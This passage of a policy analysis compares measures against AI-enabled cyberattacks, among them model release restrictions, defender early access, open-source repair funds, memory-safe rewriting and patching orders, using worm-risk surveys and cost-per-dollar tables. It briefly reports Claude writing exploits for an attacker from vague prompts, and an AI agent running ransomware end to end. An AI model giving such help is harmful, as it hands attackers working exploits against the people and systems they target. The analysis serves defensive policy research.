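Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, which also keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued in Fortune (2026) that open-source models are the fastest way to give all defenders what attackers already have. The best open-source models are mostly Chinese, so restricting American models could make American defenders more dependent on Chinese ones.

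The order also interrupted work unrelated to security. Anthropic said the government was recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but neither of its statements gives a figure for lost revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure of the cost to society. If customers would have spent $10 million a day on Fable and instead spent $8 million of it on rival models, Anthropic would have lost $190 million over the nineteen days, but most of that would have gone to its competitors. The loss to society is the value of work that people did worse, later or not at all. If five million people each lost ten minutes a day, worth $5, the loss would be $475 million over the same period. These figures are invented, but they suggest that the cost to ordinary users could easily exceed the cost to defenders.

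Repeated restrictions would also burden organizations by making them prepare to lose a model without notice. Aspen Digital says they must now plan for this.

### Do restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers?

During the ban, Joshua Saxe, who has had a long career in cybersecurity, argued in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that attackers could already get into most networks when they chose to. In his experience, hired testers reached their goals alarmingly often. He therefore thought more zero-days would add little to what attackers can do. Defenders, he argued, are short of labor, and AI could eventually give each security engineer a hundred agents to find and fix problems.

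Saxe supports this by noting that successful attacks had not surged by June. He reasons that if a lack of zero-days had been holding attackers back, AI would have led to many more breaches, and enough would have become public for people to notice. He also points to past fears about security tools such as Metasploit, a toolkit for running exploits. He thinks these tools helped defenders more than attackers.

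The absence of a surge in attacks is weaker evidence than it seems. In June the most capable models had been available for only two months, mostly to vetted defenders, so the absence may be partly due to the restrictions Saxe opposes. Attackers too may be short of labor. The man in Addis Ababa supplied vague prompts, and Claude did the research and wrote the exploits. That kind of help could increase the number of attacks even if zero-days were never scarce. Metasploit, by contrast, left most of the thinking to its user.

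Events since June count somewhat against Saxe's view but don't refute it. Aspen Digital lists a zero-day exploit that Google believes criminals developed with AI, and ransomware run from start to finish by an AI agent that rewrote its own failing code in 31 seconds. Both show that attackers can use AI, but not how much extra harm they do with it. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that the wave of critical flaws in October was when AI's cyber risks began to materialize. Yet the PHP flaws, the most alarming of that wave, led to few confirmed break-ins. Lambert's best guess is that defenders have been working harder, out of public view, to patch the internet.

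The best case for restriction holds even if Saxe is right about how much defenders gain. AISI describes the open-weight gap as preparation time for defenders who have the best closed models. Its analysis doesn't call for release restrictions, but the reasoning supports a selective one, in which defenders of widely used software get the model first. A needless restriction is also easier to correct than a mistaken release, because a government can lift it, as the United States did in June, while nobody can recall parameters that attackers have downloaded. This matters most for a rare disaster such as a destructive computer worm, for which a GovAI survey puts dollar values on delay.

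Let b be the harm that a month of unrestricted use by defenders would avert, and r the share of that benefit that survives when only vetted defenders have the model. A restriction then helps if

a > (1 − r) × b

Suppose attackers' use of the model would add 40 units of harm a month and defenders' use would avert 100. Releasing it to everyone would then do more good than harm, as Saxe says. But if vetted defenders account for 70 of those 100 units, restricting the model to them would be better still, because it would prevent 40 units of harm and allow only 30 that other defenders would have averted. If vetted defenders account for only 50, the restriction would allow 50 units of harm to prevent 40, so releasing the model to everyone would be better.

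Saxe and the supporters of restriction therefore disagree about r as well as a. A few companies make the main browsers and operating systems, which suggests a high r. The PHP case also suggests a high r, because although Calif began its audit with GPT-5.6 Sol three weeks after the broad release, it was working with OpenAI and would probably have received the model anyway. Saxe would reply that progress comes from students, hobbyists and ordinary security staff whom no vetting scheme would include. Vetted companies also can't fix misconfigured servers at hospitals they don't know about.

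Better evidence on a may come from the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters in November. If a lack of capable models was holding attackers back, break-ins at reasonably well-defended organizations should rise over the following months. National totals are too noisy to show such a rise, so investigators would have to record which model attackers used and whether an older one would have been enough. If most attackers are still succeeding with models from 2025, withholding the newest one averts little harm.

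To estimate r, AI companies could compare how many serious flaws defenders outside the vetted groups fix in the months before and after a model becomes generally available. They could also hire independent reviewers to trace a random sample of blocked requests. The reviewers would need to find out who sent each request and what the sender did next, because a block delays an attacker by only a few hours if they download GLM-5.2 the same afternoon.

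## One attempt to compare release policies directly: the GovAI survey on computer worms

The value of a delay depends on how much extra harm attackers would do each month if they had the model. In a GovAI study, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate this harm in dollars for one kind of attack. They also asked experts and forecasters how much two release policies would reduce the danger.

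A worm is malicious software that copies itself from computer to computer, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each one. The study covers worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. The two most damaging struck in 2017. WannaCry, which came from North Korea, did roughly $1 billion of damage, and NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine, did about $10 billion.

### Why one kind of exploit matters so much

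Both worms used EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed for spying. A hacking group leaked it in April 2017, and both worms appeared within eleven weeks. No other major worm has struck since 2009, so Halstead and Righetti infer that the exploit is the hardest part of a worm to get. They define an "elite exploit" as one that needs no action by the victim, lets the attacker run programs remotely with at least administrator rights, and works on more than 10 million machines. They think one would sell for around $10 million.

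The leak also provides some evidence against their view. Anyone could download EternalBlue, and lone hackers far outnumber states, but states launched both destructive worms. Writing the worm itself must therefore take some skill, and an AI model that only supplied the exploit would raise the risk less.

Either worm could have done far more damage. A researcher stopped most of WannaCry after seven hours by registering a web address that served as its off switch. NotPetya spread only inside the networks of organizations that used a Ukrainian accounting program. Halstead and Righetti take $150 billion as a rough upper limit for a future worm, based on scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's that cost between $85 billion and $193 billion. Extending WannaCry's early growth for another 13 hours gives $3.9 trillion, but they reject that figure because the worm would run out of targets and owners would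 disconnect their machines.

### What respondents had to imagine

Respondents had to assume that an open-weight model with no safeguards enabled a quarter of individual professional hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. The study estimates that there are 10,000 to 100,000 individual professional hackers, so at least 2,500 people would gain the ability.

The first wave, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents. Thirteen were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and eight were cybersecurity experts. The second wave, in December and January, again had 13 superforecasters but only four experts. With so few experts, one or two people can move the median. The authors recruited experts who were easy to reach, and some of them had also commented on drafts of the study.

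All respondents answered before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The median expert expected the capability in 2031 or 2032 (the study gives both years), and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030. Halstead and Righetti now think these dates are too late. They find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Mythos and without safeguards would already be enough.

Kimi K3.1 Pro may be such a model, since it matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, but that result doesn't show that thousands of hackers could write elite exploits with it. Mythos Preview produced an exploit for the FreeBSD operating system that met every condition except the number of machines, but it did so for an expert team with a large computing budget.

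### How much the capability adds

The table gives the median answers for 2026. The two chances without the capability are calculated from the increases the study reports, which are 3.5-fold for experts and threefold for superforecasters.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more, without further AI progress | 12% | 5% |
| The same, with the capability widely available | 41% | 15% |
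| Expected damage from all such worms, without further AI progress | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same, with the capability widely available | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Halstead and Righetti also built a risk model, which estimates the damage from only the first major worm of the year. It divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the strongest states. For each class, p is the chance that its members are able to launch a worm, multiplied by the chance that at least one of them is willing. The chance of an attack is then

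1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

and multiplying this by the damage per worm gives the expected damage. Suppose AI raises the chance that professional hackers are able from 1% to 10%. The authors think there is an 85% chance that at least one is willing, so p for this class rises from 0.85% to 8.5%. If a worm costs $30 billion on average and the other classes pose no risk, expected damage rises by $2.3 billion a year. With the study's actual inputs, the rise is roughly $1–10 billion a year.

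The estimates differ most on who would be willing to attack. For teams of about ten experienced hackers, such as criminal gangs, the authors put the yearly chance that any would be willing at 4%. The median expert said 60% and the median superforecaster 90%. If AI made all such teams capable of an attack, the authors' estimate would imply one every 25 years, and the superforecasters' estimate one almost every year. History supports the lower estimate. The gang behind Conficker, a worm that infected about 10 million machines starting in 2008, never used it for a major attack because the worm had drawn too much attention. But such teams also include terrorist groups, which might welcome the attention.

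### Why the higher estimates look too high

Halstead and Righetti find the survey's baselines of $10–15 billion a year implausible. WannaCry and NotPetya together did about $11 billion of damage, an average of somewhat less than $1 billion a year since 2009. Smaller worms probably can't make up the difference, because worms spread exponentially and so a few of the largest should account for most of the damage.

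The respondents' answers raise the same doubt. If a worm costing at least $10 billion has a 12% chance of appearing and accounts for nearly all of the $15 billion, such a worm would have to cost about $125 billion on average. The superforecasters' answers imply $200 billion, above the authors' upper limit. Medians from separate questions need not fit together exactly, and more than one worm could strike in a year, but the gap is large.

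Very unlikely disasters explain part of it. The median expert put the chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in the year at about one in 1,000. If the typical loss in that range is $3 trillion, this adds $3 billion to the expected damage. People find it hard to tell a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000, yet the difference changes the total by billions.

The respondents' ratios may be more reliable than their dollar amounts. Experts' estimates of expected damage rose 4.5-fold, and superforecasters' estimates rose 3.3-fold. With a historical baseline of $1 billion a year, these ratios imply an increase of $2.3–3.5 billion a year, well within the risk model's range.

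A later survey also makes the highest figures look doubtful. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts from May and June 2026, after Mythos Preview. The median expert expected victims to report $25 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 if AI progressed slowly, and $31 billion if it progressed rapidly. That $6 billion difference covers all reported cybercrime, while experts in the worm survey expected $52 billion of extra damage from worms alone. The comparison is loose, because many companies hit by a worm would never report their losses to the FBI, and the later survey didn't ask respondents to assume that everyone had the capability.

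### Closed models or a head start?

In the first wave, Halstead and Righetti asked how two other policies would change the risk of a $10 billion worm, compared with releasing open weights without safeguards.

Under the closed policy, developers keep their models' parameters private and train the models to refuse requests for exploits. Five testers working for a week can't find a universal jailbreak, but ten testers working for two months can. Security is strong enough to stop many individual hackers from stealing the model, but not a determined state.

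Under the head-start policy, the public gets the safeguarded version while seven defenders get an unrestricted one. The defenders are Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of security testers: Synack Red Team, Cobalt Core and HackerOne Clear. After four months, the developer publishes the parameters without safeguards.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought either policy would lower the risk. Respondents disagreed strongly about how much, and some expected little effect. Halstead and Righetti found no clear consensus on which approach would work best.

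Many respondents thought the closed policy would mainly stop less skilled attackers. Skilled ones could steal the parameters, remove the safeguards and sell exploits to everyone else. Developers could watch for suspicious requests, but would struggle to tell criminals from researchers. Respondents often doubted that the four-month head start would be enough, because defenders have so much software to protect and might not know which flaws to fix first. Some added that the later open release would cancel much of the benefit.

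The question about closed models also asked respondents to assume that no open-weight model in 2026 would be meaningfully better than Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. That assumption has turned out to be false, because the open-weight model GLM-5.2 is, according to CyberScoop, very strong at many hacking tasks. The answers therefore describe a world in which every developer, including those in China, keeps its best models closed, which no single company or government can bring about.

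The head-start policy is closer to Project Glasswing, although Glasswing included about 200 organizations instead of seven and gave them a head start of roughly seven months. The head start ended because a competitor caught up, so nobody could extend it if defenders needed more time.

Whether four months is enough depends partly on how worms spread. WannaCry tried random internet addresses, so halving the number of vulnerable machines would have roughly halved its growth rate. A worm that starts on 1,000 machines and doubles every 1.2 hours, WannaCry's rate, would reach about a million machines if defenders took 12 hours to stop it. If half the vulnerable machines had the patch, the worm would double every 2.4 hours and reach only about 32,000, which is 97% fewer.

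That works only if defenders have found the flaw that the worm uses. If they find half of the suitable flaws and everyone installs the patches for them, an attacker can still use one of the other flaws against every machine. The respondents who worried about the amount of software to protect were therefore right to focus on finding flaws. Halstead and Righetti are fairly optimistic about installation, and think it's plausible that 90% of machines running widely used software get a patch within two weeks to three months.

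### What a month of delay is worth

If attackers with the capability do extra damage at a steady rate, and a delay only postpones when they get it, each month of delay averts one twelfth of a year's extra damage.

| Basis | Extra damage per year | One month's delay | Four months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk model, low end | $1 billion | $83 million | $330 million |
| Risk model, high end | $10 billion | $830 million | $3.3 billion |
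| Historical baseline with the survey's ratios | $2.3–3.5 billion | $190–290 million | $770 million–1.2 billion |
| Superforecasters' direct estimate | $23 billion | $1.9 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Experts' direct estimate | $52 billion | $4.3 billion | $17 billion |

The largest monthly figure is about fifty times the smallest. The top three rows, from the risk model and the historical baseline, deserve more weight because the direct estimates start from baselines that are probably about ten times too high.

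Even the lower figures apply only if the delay keeps an unrestricted model from attackers. The June export-control order did not do that, so it probably averted far less than the $52–520 million that the risk model would give for a 19-day delay.

The assumption of a steady rate also conflicts with the authors' expectations. They think a release would raise the risk for up to about three months, while owners are still installing patches, and could raise or lower it after that. If the damage comes in one burst and defenders don't use the extra time, postponing $10 billion of damage by a month is worth only about $40 million, which is one month's interest on $10 billion at 5% a year.

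The risk model also assumes that AI doesn't help defenders, so every figure in the table would have to be reduced by whatever defenders lose during a delay.

Other omissions make the figures too low. The study counts only economic damage from worms and leaves out deaths in hospitals, political effects, espionage and ordinary ransomware. Ordinary crime could easily matter more. If an AI model raised the $200 billion that businesses lose to cybercrime each year by 5%, it would add $10 billion, as much as the high end of the worm estimate.

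### Can SaferAI's models price a defense?

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of attack, with nine models built for SaferAI, an AI risk management organization. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Halstead and Righetti say in hindsight that their own model should perhaps have included the number of attackers as a separate factor.

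Murray and colleagues estimated an attack's chance of success by dividing it into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. They first estimated the risk with little or no AI, then linked AI models' scores on two hacking benchmarks to changes in each factor. For one of the nine scenarios, nine experts estimated these changes, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Language models playing the part of experts supplied estimates on a larger scale. A computer simulation then combined the estimates and their uncertainty.

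In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the total risk. Risk rose significantly further if AI could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. No single factor explained most of the increase, and AI did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. The language models generally predicted lower total risk than the human experts did, and their predictions were more certain, especially about highly capable AI.

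Analysts can use models like these to estimate what a defense is worth. Suppose 100 gangs make ten attempts a year each, and each success costs the victim $1 million. An attack has three steps, which succeed 50%, 60% and 40% of the time, so 12% of attempts succeed and the yearly damage is $120 million. If faster patching cuts the first step's success rate from 50% to 40%, only 9.6% of attempts succeed, and the yearly damage falls by $24 million. The measure is worthwhile if it costs less than $24 million a year, provided the gangs don't respond by making more attempts or finding another way in.

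But someone still has to find out how much the measure lowers an attack's chance of success and what it costs. The nine models cover what AI adds to attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

The surveyed experts' estimates of how AI changes the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage varied much more than their estimates of the chance that an attack succeeds. Patches and safer code mainly lower that chance. A release restriction works largely by reducing the number of capable attackers and the attempts they make, so its value depends more on the quantities that experts find hardest to estimate.

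## The five measures on one scale

GovAI put dollar values on release policies for one kind of attack. Think tanks that study cyber defense more broadly have mostly listed priorities without giving them dollar values.

### What think tanks put first

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare restricted access to a quarantine, which provides time to respond but doesn't solve the underlying problem. Kraprayoon works at IAPS, and Ee used to work there. They want the American government to use that time for an effort like Operation Warp Speed, its crash program for Covid-19 vaccines. The government would first decide which defenders to help, starting with energy, water, transport and communications, and with software that many sectors share. It would then fund work to turn AI models into tools that a water utility can run, and pay engineers to install them. They urge speed because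 models may already find flaws faster than people can fix them, and open-weight models have trailed the best ones by only about eight months.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies wants organizations to strengthen their defenses within a few months, before rivals such as China have comparable models. Its paper *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls on Congress to require or reward finding and patching flaws, and to fund this work in open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities, which would otherwise lag behind. It also supports a 30-day government review before the release of a new frontier model, with a high bar for any longer delay.

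*Tipping the Scales*, which came out before Mythos, lists ordinary security policy first, including stricter government purchasing and more accountability for failures. Research that favors defenders, such as automatic translation of code into memory-safe languages, comes second. Caleb Withers, who wrote the paper, worries about the rising cost of running the most capable AI, because an attacker can aim an expensive model at one weak point while a defender has to pay to cover everything.

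The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, make no formal recommendations in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), but the report concludes that long-term security will depend less on restricting access than on resilience. It predicts that attackers will benefit first, because AI can speed up finding flaws and writing exploits more easily than checking alerts, coordinating teams and installing patches. According to The Record, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has given similar practical advice, telling organizations to deal with internet-facing systems first and automate updates where possible.

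These groups broadly agree that restrictions can gain time, which should be used for patching and for helping weak organizations. None of them compares what a dollar would achieve in each use, and there appears to be no published ranking that includes the costs of all five measures. IFP's Operation Patchlight combines early access with funding for repairs, so it doesn't give a separate return for each.

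*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a formal ranking, but it covers only release policies, not repair funds, rewriting or orders to patch. It models an AI company that can release a model to everyone, withhold it from everyone or give it to defenders first. Giving it to defenders first comes out best, because only that policy leaves defenders with a better model than attackers have. The paper's estimates of what each side can do come from a panel of language models.

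### Cost, speed and reach

The table brings together the figures from the individual cases. The share of harm is a percentage of the $500 billion that GovAI estimates cybercrime costs each year.

| Measure | Cost | Who pays | Time to first effect | How long the effect lasts | Share of harm it can touch | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early access | Up to $104 million for Glasswing, plus partners' staff | AI company and partners | Weeks to months | Patches last, but the head start was about seven months | 2–5% | One study with comparison groups, which could not observe installation |
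| Open-source repair | Very roughly $8,000–15,000 per fix | Charities, governments, AI companies | Months | Until the code changes or others would have fixed the flaw | 1–6% | Counts of patches, without comparison groups |
| Memory-safe rewriting | $100–880 million for 100 million lines | Charities or governments | Two years or more | Decades | 0.1–1% | Good for new code in Android, weak for translated old code |
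| Orders to patch and disconnect | Perhaps 2–10% on top of security spending | Organizations under the order | Weeks for patches, a year or more for devices | As long as someone enforces the order | 1%, for an order of the size assumed below | One comparison between agencies and other organizations |
| Release restriction | Almost nothing for the government, perhaps $100 million to $3.75 billion for users | Users, including defenders | Immediate | About five months | 0.2–4% | Good on how far open-weight models trail, very poor on attacks prevented |

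The shares are small because most cybercrime does not depend on software flaws. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports that fraud made up 85% of the losses that victims reported to the FBI for 2025. The other 15% is close to the 12% of global harm attributed earlier to exploited flaws. The comparison is rough because the FBI's figures miss many company losses and some fraud starts with stolen data.

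### Low, middle and high estimates

The harm a measure averts is H × s × f × T × (1 − m), where H is yearly harm, s is the share of that harm the measure touches, f is the fraction of that share it blocks, T is the number of years its effect lasts, and m is the fraction of the blocked harm that others would have averted anyway or that attackers move elsewhere. Dividing by the measure's cost gives the harm averted per dollar.

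Comparing the measures requires a definite size for each. Early access is one program like Glasswing, repair is a $100 million fund, and rewriting covers the Great Refactor's 100 million lines of code. The order applies to organizations whose losses from exploited flaws total $5 billion a year, which is probably far more than US federal agencies lose. The restriction keeps one new model from the public until an open-weight equivalent appears.

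In the next table, M marks a measured or documented input, E one based on other people's estimates, and A an assumption. H is $500 billion for every measure (E). The low inputs are those that give the lowest return, so m and cost run from high to low.

| Input | Early access | Repair fund | Rewriting | Order | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 1.7 / 3 / 4.9% (E) | 1 / 3 / 6% (A) | 0.1 / 0.3 / 1% (A) | 1% (A) | 0.2 / 1% (E) / 4% (A) |
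| f | 1 / 5 / 15% (A) | 0.3 / 2 / 5% (A) | 10 / 20 / 50% (A) | 2 / 15 / 25% (E) | −25 / 10 / 50% (A) |
| T, one-year horizon | 0.5 (A) | 0.5 (A) | 0 (A) | 0.75 (A) | 0.42 (M) |
| T, five-year horizon | 2 (A) | 3 (A) | 0.9 (A) | 4.75 (A) | 0.42 (M) |
| m | 80 / 60 / 40% (A) | 80 / 60 / 40% (A) | 80 / 60 / 40% (A) | 80 / 60 / 40% (A) | 0, because f allows for it (A) |
| Cost | $1 billion / $300 million (A) / $104 million (M) | $100 million (A) | $880 / 181 million (A) / $100 million (E) | $800 / 400 / 160 million a year (A) | $3.75 billion / $500 million / $100 million (A) |

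The inputs for early access draw on *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk 2026), a study of public vulnerability records. About 14% of the exploited flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 (221 of roughly 1,620) were in products of the 13 named Glasswing firms. The firms' share of the exploited flaws in CISA's catalogue was about 39%. Multiplying these shares by the 12% of harm that starts with an exploited flaw gives an s of 1.7% to 4.9%.

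Mosk also offers the best evidence so far on f. After Glasswing began, the participating firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese technology firms, which could not get the model, and vendors fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of the firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds. But the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to 26 large firms outside China, so the share may have fallen mainly because the firms disclosed many more flaws that attackers weren't using. With only 13 firms and a few months of data, Mosk could easily have missed a modest benefit. But f could also be zero, which is why the middle value is only 5%.

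The repair fund's f is lower because $100 million would pay for only about 10,000 fixes at $10,000 each. With the middle inputs, rewriting averts $120 million in losses a year once the libraries are in use, close to the $100 million a year implied by the Great Refactor's estimate if its savings arrive over 20 years. The middle cost is the $1.81 a line estimated earlier.

For the order, f is how much it may have raised the share of CISA's deadlines that agencies meet, from two to 25 percentage points. Its cost is an assumed 2%, 5% or 10% increase in the organizations' security spending, or about $8 billion a year if their share of global defense spending equals their share of losses. Covering more organizations would raise the harm averted and the cost together, so the return wouldn't change much.

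The restriction's s is the extra harm attackers could do with the model. The low and middle values, $1 billion and $5 billion a year, lie within GovAI's range for computer worms. The high value, $20 billion, also includes some everyday crime. The restriction's f subtracts the harm that excluded defenders would have prevented, and accounts for theft, copying and other ways around the restriction. The high cost is for the public losing the model completely for 150 days, at the same $25 million a day assumed for the June export-control order. The low cost is for the public getting a version with safeguards.

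The middle inputs give these sums over five years:

| Measure | Harm averted | Cost | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair fund | $15 billion × 2% × 3 × 40% = $360 million | $100 million | $3.60 |
| Early access | $15 billion × 5% × 2 × 40% = $600 million | $300 million | $2.00 |
| Order | $5 billion × 15% × 4.75 × 40% = $1.43 billion | $2 billion | $0.71 |
| Rewriting | $1.5 billion × 20% × 0.9 × 40% = $108 million | $181 million | $0.60 |
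| Restriction | $5 billion × 10% × 0.42 × 100% = $210 million | $500 million | $0.42 |

The returns for all three sets of inputs are:

| Measure | One year: low / middle / high | Five years: low / middle / high |
|---|---|---|
| Repair fund | $0.02 / 0.60 / 4.50 | $0.09 / 3.60 / 27 |
| Early access | $0.01 / 0.50 / 11 | $0.03 / 2.00 / 42 |
| Order | $0.02 / 0.56 / 3.50 | $0.02 / 0.71 / 4.50 |
| Rewriting | $0 / 0 / 0 | $0.01 / 0.60 / 14 |
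| Restriction | −$0.03 / 0.42 / 42 | −$0.03 / 0.42 / 42 |

On the middle inputs, no measure recovers its cost within one year, and rewriting achieves nothing because no translated library reaches users in that time. Over five years, the repair fund and early access return more than they cost. But the best middle return is less than nine times the worst, and an estimate that multiplies five such uncertain factors is typically off by a factor of about twelve. The ranges also overlap almost entirely. The ranking on middle inputs is therefore a starting point for testing assumptions, but only weak evidence about which measure is best.

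The repair fund's lead also depends on the fund being small enough to spend all its money on the most important software. Patching nearly all security-relevant open-source code would only roughly break even at the median cost in *Patching ~All Security-Relevant Open-Source Software?*.

Two omissions distort the comparison. The costs of early access, repair and rewriting leave out the time owners spend installing new versions, which was probably by far the largest cost of the PHP emergency. Most fixes arrive in routine updates and cost owners much less, but a program that produced many emergencies would look worse if this time were counted. The order's benefits leave out preventing espionage, the main reason for protecting federal networks, so its return of 71 cents is too low for a government that values secrecy highly.

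### Which assumptions change the order

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the other inputs at their middle values over five years. It shows the dollars of losses averted per dollar spent.

| Assumption | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Middle inputs | Repair 3.6, early access 2.0, order 0.7, rewriting 0.6, restriction 0.4 |
| Open-weight models catch up in six months | Almost the same |
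| They catch up in two years | Early access 4.0, repair 3.6, order 0.7, rewriting 0.6, restriction 0.4 |
| Patching takes three months | The same, because the middle inputs assume this |
| Patching takes a week | Repair 6.5, early access 3.6, rewriting 0.6, restriction 0.4, order below 0.1 |
| Translation costs $1 a line | Repair 3.6, early access 2.0, rewriting 1.1, order 0.7, restriction 0.4 |
| Translation costs $1,000 a line | Repair 3.6, early access 2.0, order 0.7, restriction 0.4, rewriting 0.001 |
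| Rediscovery is rare | Order 0.7, rewriting 0.6, restriction 0.4, repair 0.3, early access 0.2 |
| Rediscovery is common | Almost the same as with the middle inputs |
| Attackers move to other flaws a little | Repair 6.5, early access 3.6, order 1.3, rewriting 1.1, restriction 0.4 |
| Attackers move to other flaws a lot | Repair 0.7, early access 0.4, restriction 0.4, order 0.1, rewriting 0.1 |
| Only everyday crime counts | Repair 3.6, early access 2.0, order 0.7, rewriting 0.6, restriction below 0.1 |
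| Only rare catastrophes count | Restriction 4.2, early access 1.1, repair 0.6, order 0.1, rewriting 0.1 |

A longer wait for open-weight models doesn't make the restriction more cost-effective. If the delay lasts two years, the restriction averts almost five times as much harm, but users also go without the model for almost five times as long. Early access does become more cost-effective, because partners have longer to fix flaws before attackers catch up. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that this doubles f. Early access then ranks above the repair fund, but the gap between them is much smaller than the error in either estimate.

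Faster patching would raise the returns on early access and repair but lower the return on the patching order. The middle inputs assume that owners install half of the patches from early access and repair in time. If patching took a week and that share rose to 90%, the returns on both measures would rise by a factor of 1.8. The order would become almost worthless because organizations would already be doing most of what it requires. With an exploit ready three days after the patch, average exposure would be about 7.5 days instead of 123, so an order could remove only about 6% as much exposure as before.

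Search-based measures lose the most value when rediscovery is rare, since repairing a flaw averts little harm if attackers would never have found it. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reports an old estimate, from a model by the security researcher Katie Moussouris, that attackers' and defenders' finds overlap by 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature software. If the middle inputs correspond to 9%, an overlap of 0.8% cuts the returns of early access and repair by a factor of about eleven. The order keeps its return because it concentrates on flaws attackers already use.

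If attackers and other defenders both rediscover vulnerabilities more often, the ranking of the measures barely changes. The attackers' extra finds and the other defenders' extra fixes nearly cancel out, as in the earlier example of a repair fund.

The middle value of m, 60%, combines two effects. Other defenders would have averted 20% of the harm anyway, and attackers inflict half of the rest by other routes, so 80% × 50% = 40% of the benefit remains. If attackers redirect only a tenth of their attacks, 72% remains, and if they redirect nine tenths, 8% remains. The table does not reduce the restriction's benefit in this way, because a weaker model limits an attacker's search for every kind of flaw. This favors the restriction slightly, since an attacker could still turn to phishing.

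The order reverses most clearly for catastrophes. The last row counts only worms and assumes $10 billion of extra damage a year, the top of GovAI's range. The companies that make the main operating systems would be among the vetted defenders, so a restriction would block less of the work on defense. With an f of 50%, the restriction averts $2.1 billion of damage at a cost of $500 million. Early access also does fairly well because the table assumes that 80% of the worm risk passes through partners' products. That share may be too high, since a worm's author needs only one flaw that the partners missed.

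By contrast, restrictions may cost more than they save when the harm is everyday crime. If older models are good enough for most criminals, as Saxe's argument suggests, a new one might add only $1 billion of harm a year, and delaying it would return eight cents per dollar. So people who disagree about restrictions may agree about how well they work and differ mainly about which harm to worry about.

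### Why the next dollar belongs at the narrowest step

Calculating a separate return for each measure hides how much they depend on one another. The middle f for early access could come from finding 50% of the dangerous flaws, fixing 20% of those, and installing 50% of the fixes in time:

50% × 20% × 50% = 5%

Raising either the share found or the share installed by ten percentage points increases f to 6%. Raising the share fixed by ten points increases it to 7.5%, a gain two and a half times as large. If each of these improvements costs the same, the next dollar is best spent on the lowest share. But if raising the share fixed by ten points costs three times as much as raising the share installed by ten points, installation is the better investment.

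Finding flaws is already cheap. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) puts the cost of one Mythos search at less than $20,000. If the search produced at least 24 findings, that is under $833 each. Checking the results can cost more. Mozilla accepted 22 of 112 AI reports as vulnerabilities. If an expert paid $100–250 an hour spent half an hour to two hours on each report, checking cost about $250 to $2,550 per accepted vulnerability, excluding the cost of patching.

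Mosk's results suggest a similar bottleneck even at large companies. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, but access led to only about 470 additional disclosures a month. Mosk found no slowdown in fixing the flaws that became public, so any backlog must be mostly flaws the companies haven't disclosed yet.

Installation may be almost as narrow. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites data from the security company Qualys on flaws in CISA's catalogue. The number of instances that security teams had to deal with rose by 78%, to 527 million. The median time to close one stayed at nine days, but the teams reached a smaller share of them.

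Sistany adds that the flaws left unfixed are likely to be more dangerous than average, because teams clear cheap fixes first and the backlog fills with mistakes in a program's basic design, which are expensive to change and often valuable to attackers. Sistany has no measurements to support this argument and gives counterexamples, such as parser flaws that are cheap to fix and very dangerous. If the argument is broadly right, raising the share of flaws fixed from 20% to 30% averts less harm than the simple multiplication implies, and fixing the last few percent averts more.

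Because the steps multiply, two measures together can achieve more than the sum of their separate gains. Suppose a neglected group of projects finds 20% of its flaws, fixes 20% of those and installs half of the fixes, so f is 2%. Doubling either the share found or the share fixed raises f to 4%, a gain of two percentage points. Doubling both raises it to 8%, a gain of six points rather than four. This supports Operation Patchlight's combination of early access and repair money. It also explains why Ee and Kraprayoon think a head start would be wasted without help for weak defenders.

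Other pairs of measures are substitutes, such as rewriting a library and repairing its old C code. Similarly, faster voluntary patching achieves less if an order already makes everyone patch within three days. A program should therefore fund either repair or rewriting for a given library, and judge each measure by what it adds to those already in place.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study a related choice for defenders of AI systems. The defender can pay to find weaknesses before an attack and to repair the system faster after a break-in. Depending on the costs, it is best to fund both, one or neither, so even complementary measures shouldn't always get equal budgets. They also show that faster repair can shorten a break-in without making it less likely, so counting incidents would not capture this benefit.

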